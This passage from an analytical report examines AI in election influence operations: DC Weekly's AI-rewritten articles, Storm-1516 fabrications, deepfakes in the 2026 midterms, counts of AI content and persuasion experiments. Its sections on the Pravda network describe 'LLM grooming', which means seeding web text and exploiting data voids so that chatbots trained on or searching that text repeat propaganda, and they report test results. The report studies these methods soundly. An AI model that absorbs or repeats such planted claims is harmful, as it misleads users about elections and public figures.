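Entropy is zero when an article is entirely about one topic and rises as the mix of topics becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of 55%, though Wack and colleagues call the new figure almost twice the old one. Because the average measures the mix within each article, a site could cover many more subjects without raising it, as long as each article stuck to one.

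A second test gives more direct evidence that the content changed. A language model scored articles from June and October on how clearly they dealt with four subjects:

| Subject | June 2023, before AI | October 2023, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The site's coverage of guns and crime more likely increased because it now took many of its stories from Fox News than because Hamas attacked Israel in October. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for articles about Israel and Ukraine. AI helped the site change sources because it could rewrite mainstream articles with the slant the operators wanted and translate Russian state media into English. The operators may not have planned the new mix of subjects, which could have resulted from the change in sources.

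To test whether quality suffered, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed American adults articles from this set. They analysed the answers of 880 people, who rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings were almost identical, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

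This is good evidence that the switch did not ruin the articles. The experiment did not compare AI with Russian propagandists, because staff at other outlets had written the copied articles. It also provides little evidence about the planted stories, which were only a small part of the site. Most of the 22,889 articles served to make DC Weekly look like a working newsroom.

The study covers a single site, so it can't show whether other operations gained as much from AI. It includes no count of the site's readers, and people in a paid survey read articles they might never have opened otherwise. The study supports the point about volume and credibility for which Schroeder and colleagues cite it. Their other claim, that fabricated outlets "influence" public debates, needs evidence about the debates themselves.

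### Eleven stories about Zelensky

Some of that evidence came out in late 2026, months after the *Science* article. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Linvill and Warren about their new paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Linvill and Warren studied whether Russian stories changed what people talked about, rather than whether they changed votes, as researchers have done for the 2016 Twitter operation.

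They followed 11 Storm-1516 stories about Zelensky over a year and a half. Each accused him or his wife of an extravagant purchase, such as a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti sports car or a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. These details made the stories easy to track. For example, hardly anyone had used the words "Zelensky" and "Cartier" together before the Russians did, and anyone discussing the story had to name Cartier.

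The researchers could therefore count posts on X instead of collecting millions of them. For each story, they calculated the share of posts mentioning Zelensky that also mentioned the keyword. They compared this share in the weeks before the story appeared, when it was close to zero, with the share afterwards. They also read a large sample of complete posts to check that they had interpreted the counts correctly.

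In the week after a story about an invented purchase appeared, it made up about 8% of all posts about Zelensky on average. There were almost no such posts beforehand, so there is little doubt that the planted story caused them. The paper also tracks Google searches related to the stories. These are a sign of curiosity more than belief, since someone who looks up Zelensky's yachts may be checking whether they exist.

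The 8% includes posts that mocked or debunked the story, and some of the accounts may have been fake. The average for everything Storm-1516 invented is probably lower, because the 11 stories were well documented and a story that nobody noticed is less likely to be. Still, Linvill argues that such operations can succeed without changing anyone's mind, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe.

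This makes the word "influence" defensible if it means changing what people talk about. The study does not separate the effect of fabricated outlets from that of influencers. It also does not isolate the effect of AI, and a story about a Bugatti can spread with just one convincing forgery and people willing to share it.

### The Pravda network

DC Weekly was built to look convincing to human readers. The Pravda network may have a different audience. It shares only its name, the Russian word for "truth", with the newspaper Pravda. Its roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day.

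In Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the rating company NewsGuard describes the network's aim as influencing chatbots rather than persuading people directly. The American Sunlight Project calls this tactic "LLM grooming", after the abbreviation for large language models. It could work in two ways:

- Training: developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web to train a model. If false stories are common enough in that text, the model may learn to repeat them.
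- Search: many chatbots look up current web pages before they answer. A false story can then enter an answer within hours, without any change to the model.

The network and its output are real, but the claim that its operators built it for chatbots is an inference, based mainly on the huge volume and the lack of original content. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, distinguishes deliberate attempts to influence chatbots from the unintended effects of a campaign like Storm-1516. Chatbots can pick up an invented story once enough fringe sites have repeated it, even if its makers meant it only for people.

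### Do chatbots repeat the stories?

Tests have produced failure rates from 5% to about 70%. The tests differ in the questions asked and in what counted as a failure.

| Test | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | Stories from 167 fake news sites | About a third of answers repeated them |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 33% repeated them |
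| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited Pravda sites |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Controversial topics in the news | More than 28% repeated false claims |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | False stories from Russia, China and Iran | About a quarter failed to debunk them |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated them |

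The June 2024 test covered John Mark Dougan's sites, including the "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post". The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces its results, which include 245 answers that debunked a story and 144 refusals. NewsGuard's January 2026 audit covered 11 AI tools but was not limited to Russian claims. Only the March and April 2025 tests dealt specifically with the Pravda network, and their results differ sharply.

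In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in eight separate sessions each, four in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used them to support disinformation. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

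Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The last point could explain much of the gap between their results and NewsGuard's. Timing may explain some too, because companies fix failures that become public. For example, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the queries that had gone wrong after NPR showed them to Microsoft. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions a month after its report, so some chatbots may already have improved on those.

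Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations of Pravda sites to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations came from the ten most specific questions, where about 11% of answers cited the network. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

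That argument works against grooming through training, but less well against grooming through search. An operator who wanted to reach chatbots through search would do best with subjects that nobody else had covered, and could create such a void by inventing an event. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Their results show that ordinary users would rarely have encountered Pravda's claims in 2025, but not whether anyone was trying to plant them.

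The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately looked for such voids, using questions about claims that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered, such as the supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and repeated the claim in 70% and 71% of them, respectively. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. About 20% of Claude's 128 answers and 34% of Mistral's therefore misled the reader outright.

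The researchers also tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. Among 34 matched answers, the number that drew on the blocked sites fell from 30 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change, perhaps because other sites had already copied the stories. With so few answers, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

For more typical news stories, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is probably a better guide. For each of 15 false stories, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters and did better than ordinary search results. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. In one partial failure, Meta AI repeated an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France, then mentioned in the sixth paragraph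 that it could find no official confirmation.

### The 2026 midterms

Domestic campaigns used deepfakes openly before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a labelled AI video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes how Talarico's likeness called "radicalised white men" the greatest domestic terrorist threat, then added "So true", in the video, which he never filmed. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, reports that a conservative nonprofit released several more AI advertisements that distorted his words and positions.

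On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an anonymous video showed a man who claimed to be Talarico's former student and falsely accused him of misconduct. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported the next day that the real man whose name the video used denied being in it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, more than 850,000 people viewed the video on its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. That figure is probably a count of views rather than people, and many of the viewers may not have been Texas voters.

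Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, judged the video very likely to be a deepfake. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a group that had made almost the same accusation against Walz two years earlier using an impersonator. If Graphika is right, AI has now replaced the impersonator, while the story and the method of spreading it are much the same.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Talarico had faced an accusation of sexual abuse. Gemini and Copilot repeated the false claim, as did the AI Overview at the top of Google's results, although none of the pages it cited covered the subject. The question was difficult because someone had accused him, but in a fake video, and a useful answer would have had to explain that. Reliable reports were also still scarce, creating the kind of data void that Alyukov and colleagues describe.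 Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident. Nobody has reported how many voters asked chatbots about Talarico.

Storm-1516 had been quiet in American politics before this. NewsGuard found that it had turned to France and Germany and spread 30 false claims that reached "hundreds of millions of viewers". The two countries have about 150 million people combined, so this figure too must largely reflect repeated views or audiences elsewhere.

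Another Russian campaign used deepfakes of celebrities who told Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes blamed Russia in comments to Politico. Their statement is worth taking seriously because both sit on intelligence committees and see classified reports. But they are also Democrats, the party under attack, and the public can't check what they saw.

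Iranian operatives tried to place fabricated stories in real news outlets instead of inventing their own. In October, OpenAI reported that they had used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary journalists and had offered almost 100 stories to small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some editors published them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes this case alongside tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories. Most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated pictures, audio or video, even when they had made them.

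Monitors mostly reported such operations one at a time, without a common count like Lupa's in Brazil. X removed a network of 200,000 accounts. In October, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still treated the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. The groups identifying these campaigns had also changed. In 2024, US intelligence agencies publicly named Russia as the source of the Walz video. Dean Jackson told Linvill and Warren that by 2026 the government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. A private company and independent researchers publicly attributed the Talarico video.

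## How common was AI content across elections?

In 2024, people used AI for political purposes in most countries that held competitive national elections. Still, AI fakes generally made up only 1% to 6% of the falsehoods that fact-checkers examined. Neither finding measures how much AI content voters saw, and both may be out of date.

### Why a list of incidents is not enough

Most cross-national figures come from lists of known cases. Measuring how common AI content was also requires a total to compare those cases with. Suppose fact-checkers find 20 AI fakes among 2,000 election falsehoods in one country and 10 among 100 in another. The first country has twice as many AI fakes, but they make up only 1% of its falsehoods, compared with 10% in the second.

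The right denominator depends on the question. Researchers can measure how much election lying relies on AI by dividing by all the falsehoods in a sample, and how much parties use AI by dividing by all the parties' posts. None of the counts below measures how much AI content voters encounter, which would require data on everything political they saw and how often they saw it.

A list also gives every case the same weight, so the 50 million phone calls with cloned voices in India could be one entry, just like a clip that nobody watched. Like the Oxford count of countries, a list also gets longer when people search more thoroughly. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, a tracker of publicly reported deepfakes, starts in September 2023, about a month before an election in Slovakia. Fake audio of a Slovak party leader discussing vote rigging and higher beer prices got worldwide coverage,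 and journalists paid more attention to such fakes afterwards.

### 215 incidents in 50 countries

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland, recorded 215 incidents of generative AI use in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) reports at least one incident in 40 of these countries (80%). Nine in ten incidents involved making content, such as audio, pictures, videos or posts. Candidates and parties were responsible for 25% of the incidents, foreign actors for 20% and others for 9%. The source of the remaining 46% was unknown.

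In the 80% figure, a country with one incident counts as much as a country with 30, so even rare use of AI can produce a high percentage. If the 215 incidents had been spread across the 50 countries at random, about 49 countries would have had at least one. Ten countries had none, so either the incidents or the journalists who reported them must have been concentrated in certain places.

IPIE collected reported uses of AI in elections from media around the world and had a scientific panel vet them. IPIE (2025) classified 69% of the incidents as harmful but also describes them as "portrayed as having a harmful role", so the figure partly reflects press coverage. Harmless uses, such as a party translating a leaflet with AI, rarely make the news. IPIE acknowledged that AI's effect on any particular election is difficult to measure.

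The list covers much more than deception. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* wrongly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, although it also reports that IPIE considered 38% of the uses by parties and candidates beneficial. The list does support the claim that AI was present in many elections. In May 2025, IPIE's lead researcher, Inga Trauthig, called the use of AI in campaigns "no longer speculative or theoretical". In their first preprint, from the same month, Schroeder and colleagues called AI-supported interference "no longer hypothetical". Trauthig's statement is easier to defend because it also covers ordinary campaigning.

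### 78 cases, half of them not deceptive

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined a shorter list compiled by WIRED. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they classified each case by whether somebody intended to deceive. They counted 39 of the 78 as non-deceptive, including satire, openly translated speeches and chatbot errors. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, leaving 35 cases of political deception.

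This is less alarming than IPIE's 69%, but the two figures differ in whether they measure harm or deceptive intent. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date does harm without anyone intending to deceive, so it could count as harmful on one list and non-deceptive on the other.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars, and one video on the list had been made with a hired actor and no AI. This is good evidence that few of the known fakes depended on AI. It is weaker evidence about operations that need large quantities of material, as DC Weekly did, because 10,000 videos at a few hundred dollars each would cost millions.

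WIRED included a case only if it or another outlet had a "high degree of certainty" that someone had used generative AI, according to the *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information*. That rule excludes most false alarms but also convincing fakes that nobody can confirm, and WIRED expected its list to be an undercount. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, but point out that the German Marshall Fund's list was similar in size, with 133 entries. IPIE's list, published later, is almost three times as long as WIRED's.

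Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, combined two such trackers and described the result as uses that "came to public attention". They sorted these uses into types that include informing, campaigning and dissenting as well as disinforming and defaming. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative*, a study of six countries, explains that some uses never become public because campaigns often have little to gain from disclosing that they used AI.

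### Viral cases in Europe and the United States

Britain's Alan Turing Institute used a narrower definition and found a much lower rate. In May 2024 it found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, or 17%, TechInformed reported. IPIE, which found 80%, included campaigning as well as interference, looked only at competitive elections and covered all of 2024. The Turing count stopped before most of that year's big votes and included many from 2023, when the tools were newer.

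The institute then counted fakes that had gone viral. It confirmed 16 in Britain's general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. It reported "far higher", though still fairly moderate, volumes for the US presidential election (Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024)). A count of viral cases comes closer to measuring what people saw than a list of everything reported, but it leaves out fakes that each reached a small audience and together could have reached many people.

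Most of the viral AI fakes in Britain came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) adds that ordinary bots were a bigger problem, posting thousands of fake comments to make a party or policy look popular. That comparison holds only if investigators could tell which comments a language model had written. They identified AI text in CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation that used chatbots to rewrite real news stories, because its operators had left prompts in many of the articles. Similar leftovers exposed DC Weekly and the Chinese content farm that targeted Taiwan, so counts of AI text depend heavily on operators being careless.

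In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Sam Stockwell told Parliament in January 2025 that there was little misleading AI content in 2024 compared with false statements by politicians and influencers. He also described harms that can occur even when such content is rare. Several women politicians were distressed by deepfake pornography of themselves, and a real candidate received abuse after people concluded from an edited profile picture that he did not exist. The institute's evidence drew mainly on published reporting.

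### What Meta's 1% measures

Meta published the most widely quoted low figure. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. Meta's outside fact-checking partners supplied the ratings, as Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) notes. Clegg's list of elections includes India, Indonesia and the United States but not Taiwan.

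Writers often shorten this to "less than 1% of election misinformation", which is a different claim. Clegg counted only AI items about political and social topics but divided them by misinformation on every subject. If a quarter of the total was political, AI's share of political misinformation could have been almost 4%. Clegg gives neither the number of AI items nor the total, so nobody outside the company can calculate that share.

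Other fact-checkers published percentages for 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects the figures for Logically Facts, Bangladesh and the News Literacy Project.

| Fact-checkers | What they checked | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's partners | Misinformation on all subjects during major elections | Less than 1%, counting only political and social AI items |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
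| Fact-checkers in Bangladesh | Content they examined | 1.9% |
| Project Shakti, India | Election content | 2% |
| BOOM, India | 258 election fact-checks | 4.7% |
| News Literacy Project, United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |

The highest figures come from two organisations that looked specifically at election falsehoods, which fits the explanation that Meta's denominator was too broad. But even 6% is small, and cheapfakes were much more common. The News Literacy Project found them seven times as often as AI content, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

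Meta's figure also depends on somebody recognising that a post was made with AI. Clegg told reporters that Meta's AI detection systems were imperfect and that people could tamper with watermarks, according to Rappler's *AI-generated election content not happening at systematic level*. He argued that this mattered little, because fact-checkers should catch a false post whoever or whatever had made it. That approach is sensible for moderation, but it can undercount AI content, because a post marked as false without being recognised as AI-made is included in the total but not in the AI count.

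The figure also doesn't measure how many people saw the AI content, as PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) pointed out. It covers only Meta's platforms. Clegg wrote that influence operations had moved much of their work to platforms with fewer safeguards, and that Russian videos about the US election had appeared on X and Telegram instead.

Clegg also reported that in the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, their running mates and President Biden. This is only a rough measure of demand for such images, since many of the requests were probably harmless and one person could make dozens. Anyone Meta refused could also try another company's tool.

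### Operations with hardly any audience

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert operations that used its models in three months, including STOIC's. None seemed to have gained meaningful engagement or reach from using its services. In October OpenAI published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). By then it had stopped more than 20 attempts to misuse its models that year, and none of the activity aimed at elections had gone viral or built a lasting audience, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Sees Continued Attempts By Threat Actors To Use Its Models* (2024).

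This is useful evidence that AI does not attract an audience by itself. But OpenAI could count only the operations it caught, and it stopped some campaigns, such as STOIC's posts about India, before they had time to gain followers. An operator who ran an openly available model on a private server would not appear in OpenAI's records.

Similarly, Clegg reported that the roughly 20 covert networks Meta removed in 2024 had made only "incremental" gains in productivity and content from AI, and that most had struggled to attract real followers.

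### Who benefits from a high or low figure

Meta and OpenAI both sell or give away tools that can make deepfakes, so a low figure helps them argue against strict rules and suggests that their safeguards worked. But Simon and Altay observe that AI companies can also gain from fears about their products, because a technology that could swing an election seems more valuable to buyers.

Researchers who study threats to elections also have an interest in the threat looking serious, because that makes it easier to get funding and press coverage. The sceptics had a position to defend as well, because Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation and Simon had published a similar argument in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute later published work by all three. Simon and Altay rely on Meta's figure, the Turing counts and Kapoor and Narayanan's review,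 so their agreement with these sources does not independently confirm them.

This is a reason to prefer counts that others can check, though it doesn't make any of the figures wrong. IPIE opened its database to the public and Kapoor and Narayanan published their classifications, while Meta released only a single percentage.

### The case that the fears were overblown

Simon and Altay argue that three things must happen before AI misinformation can do much damage. AI has to increase the supply of falsehoods more than that of reliable information, the falsehoods have to reach people, and those people have to be persuaded. They accept the first for the sake of argument and see the second as the main obstacle, because voters already receive more political messages during a campaign than they can take in.

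They also think demand matters more than supply. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to look for it because it fits what they already believe, and they had plenty to choose from before generative AI. Extra supply changes little unless some demand was unmet. They also cite a review of 40 field experiments in the United States, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how people vote in general elections.

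Their argument works well for a fake posted by an unknown account, but less well when somebody with a large following shares one. Simon and Altay expect trusted sources to avoid deceptive AI because being caught would ruin their reputations. Yet a fake parody video of Harris reached its peak after Elon Musk reposted it, and Gilbert + Tobin report that the ten most influential accounts that shared it had all posted misleading content before, evidently without ruining their reputations. Simon and Altay also make an exception for data voids, like the one in which chatbots repeated the false accusation against Talarico.

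*Generative Propaganda* gives a different reason for the small number of deceptive fakes. It found that political consultants, influencers and other creators often made their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit legal and reputational risks. If fear of those risks kept the number down, deceptive fakes could become more common wherever enforcement is weak or creators are anonymous, even if voters' attention stays limited.

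### Three replies to the low counts

Much political material circulates in private messages, where fact-checkers can't see it. This is a serious gap, but the best evidence on private messages so far, the study of Indian WhatsApp groups, found AI in only about 1% of viral messages. A study of South Africa's 2024 election that Simon and Altay quote also found only a handful of AI items on open and closed platforms, most of them crude. Both results make it less likely that a large amount of AI content went unseen in 2024, but they provide little evidence about private groups in other countries.

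A second reply is that people catch only the bad fakes. This is almost certainly true of text, as the leftover prompts suggest, and it means every percentage in the table above is a minimum. Simon and Altay answer that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces such as strange gaps between polls and results. That is a good argument against a large effect on votes, but it doesn't show that AI content was rare, because unnoticed AI text could be common and still persuade hardly anyone. Simon and Altay accept that subtle influence remains possible and that researchers need much better data.

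The third reply, that the tools of 2024 were weaker than today's, has become the strongest. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, found that the tools had "rapidly evolved" within a year and that some of the new fakes were harder to debunk. Others had expected this while researchers were still counting the 2024 cases. The Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse* found less AI disinformation than predicted but expected the risks to grow. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, which advises election authorities, predicted more synthetic content and argued that such content can harm democracy without changing who wins.

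Kapoor and Narayanan had heard such warnings before, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. The predicted flood of AI misinformation didn't come either time. This record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but finding out what newer tools do requires newer counts.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

There is no worldwide count for 2025 comparable to IPIE's. CIVICUS links this absence to a drop in news coverage of election deepfakes. Most such counts rely on news reports, so one for 2025 might have been lower than IPIE's even if people had used AI more.

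Some national counts give AI content as a share of a known total. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy* found AI content in about 7% of the Facebook and Instagram posts by accounts of the far-right party Alternative for Germany before the country's February 2025 election. This shows how often the party used AI in its campaigning, but not how often it deceived anyone. Because the figure is a share of everything those accounts posted, it can't be compared with Ireland's 15%, which is a share of the items that researchers chose to report to platforms.

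The best evidence of a change over time comes from Brazil, where the share of Lupa's fact-checks that involved AI content rose from an estimated 6% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. But those checks cover all subjects, and 2025 was not an election year. Part of the rise could also reflect better detection or more interest in AI among Lupa's staff.

Researchers who monitored the Dutch election of October 2025 found relatively little AI content, but some deepfake posts got 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026). A count of posts can therefore understate AI content's share of engagement. If 1% of posts were AI-made and each got 23 times the usual engagement, they would receive about 19% of all engagement. That share would be lower if only some of them did that well.

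A poll for Demos, a think tank that wants new rules on deepfakes, asked people in Britain what they remembered seeing before the local elections of May 2026. The Independent's *UK faces 'democratic emergency' as 16 million see political deepfakes online* (2026) reports that 30% of adults recalled seeing political deepfakes or other AI-generated content, and 16% recalled seeing political deepfakes more than five times. The 30% includes AI content that may have been harmless or clearly labelled. The poll also misses fakes that people took for real, and it may count genuine videos that people remembered as fakes. The Indonesian survey avoided part of this problem by asking about two known deepfakes.

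## Did influence operations change opinions or votes?

Nobody has shown that AI fakes or AI-run accounts changed the result of an election. The best study of an older operation, Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, found no meaningful link between exposure to its posts and people's opinions or votes. AI can persuade people in experiments, sometimes better than champion debaters can. But participants had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics, and hardly anyone gives that much attention to a post in a feed.

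### Russia's Twitter accounts in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, had staff pose as Americans on social media before the 2016 US presidential election. Schroeder and colleagues use its Twitter operation as their main example of such a campaign before generative AI. They cite *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) for the operation's results.

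The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. Eady and colleagues also collected the posts made in the eight months before the election by every account these people followed, and picked out those from accounts Twitter later identified as Russian. They then compared the change in each person's views with the number of Russian posts in that person's timeline.

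One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

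People with more Russian posts in their timelines did not move towards Trump's positions on eight policy issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, Eady and colleagues ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small.

For votes, the study's best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's support among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The study compared this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which it called the closest state he won. Michigan was closer, at 0.23 points, but Wisconsin is a sensible comparison because Hillary Clinton needed both states and Pennsylvania to win.

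The top of the interval is slightly above the Wisconsin margin, but it applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If Trump gained 0.78 points among them, all from Clinton, and nobody else was affected, the margin among all voters would change by about 0.3 points. The operation on Twitter is therefore unlikely to have decided the election, even if its effect was at the top of the interval.

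The study could measure only potential exposure, because nobody can tell which posts a person actually looked at. The timelines contained 1.2 billion posts, or more than 3,000 a day for the average respondent, far more than most people read. The data are also observational, so people with many Russian posts in their timelines may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not account for.

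The results mostly apply to committed Republicans, who received most of the posts. The posts might have affected undecided voters differently. The study also leaves out the emails that Russia allegedly hacked and leaked, and Facebook, where 126 million users could have seen Russian material over two years.

### Does the *Science* article report the study correctly?

Schroeder and colleagues write that the operation had no detectable effects on "opinions or turnout" and that "only 1% of users saw 70% of its content". They report the main result correctly but change two details.

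Eady and colleagues calculated a share of exposures, not of content. Suppose one person has 700 Russian posts in their timeline and 99 other people have 300 between them. The first person accounts for 70% of the exposures, even if the agency wrote 100,000 posts and less than 1% of them appeared in that person's timeline. In the study, "1% of users" means about 15 survey respondents, each with more than 100 Russian posts a day in their timeline. With so few people, another sample might have given a rather different percentage.

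The study also did not test turnout separately. It counted staying at home only in a combined measure, which treated a Clinton supporter who did not vote the same as one who switched to Trump or a minor candidate. The difference matters because one of the operation's aims was probably to discourage disaffected liberals from voting. The phrase "opinions or votes" would have been more accurate.

Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency had other aims, including spreading distrust, and do not claim that it failed entirely. They use the study to argue that human operations were slow and expensive, and that AI could remove those limits. But more posts would not necessarily have helped the agency, because its posts were reaching the wrong people and competing with far more ordinary news.

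### AI can write the posts

Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) ran two tests in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. They first gave 13 models 2,200 requests for short news items, social media profiles, posts and replies that an operator would need. The requested material included a false election date for British voters and accusations that a member of parliament had misused campaign money. Only three models explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests in either of the two main categories.

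Many of the requests looked harmless, so this is less alarming than it sounds. A novelist, for example, might want a profile for a left-wing resident of a particular town. Williams and colleagues don't claim that a model should always refuse to write one, and they found that the models that refused malicious requests also refused to answer some ordinary questions about elections.

They then showed AI-written and human-written items to 2,340 people and asked who had written each one. For nine of the 13 models, people mistook the output for human writing more than half the time. Schroeder and colleagues cite the study for the claim that AI can cheaply create falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans. Two models, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were rated more human-like than the human writers, but neither was in the experiment about a false voting date. Newer models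 generally did better than older ones, and the newest in the study dates from April 2024, so today's models would probably do better still.

Ten articles a day from a commercial writing service would cost about $4,500 a month, compared with 30 cents from Gemini. A post that sounds human may not change anyone's mind, and the study did not test persuasion. Wack and colleagues did, and found no clear evidence that AI made DC Weekly's articles more or less persuasive.

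### Removing a false belief and planting one

Schroeder and colleagues also write that language models "have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings". Their source is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

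Pennycook and Rand also co-wrote the *Science* article, so they knew what the experiment had tested. The sentence is correct, but it appears in a passage about manipulation, whereas the experiment made people's beliefs more accurate. The AI had real evidence to cite and could answer each person's particular reasons. A model that promotes a conspiracy theory has to mislead people or make things up, and it may fail to persuade those who check its claims.

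*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. That research supports the warning about swarms better than the 2024 experiment does.

### The large persuasion experiments

Two much larger projects appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had appeared earlier as a preprint. Each of its 76,977 participants in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again.

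On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. This does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees and someone who moves from 60 to 70 already agreed. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

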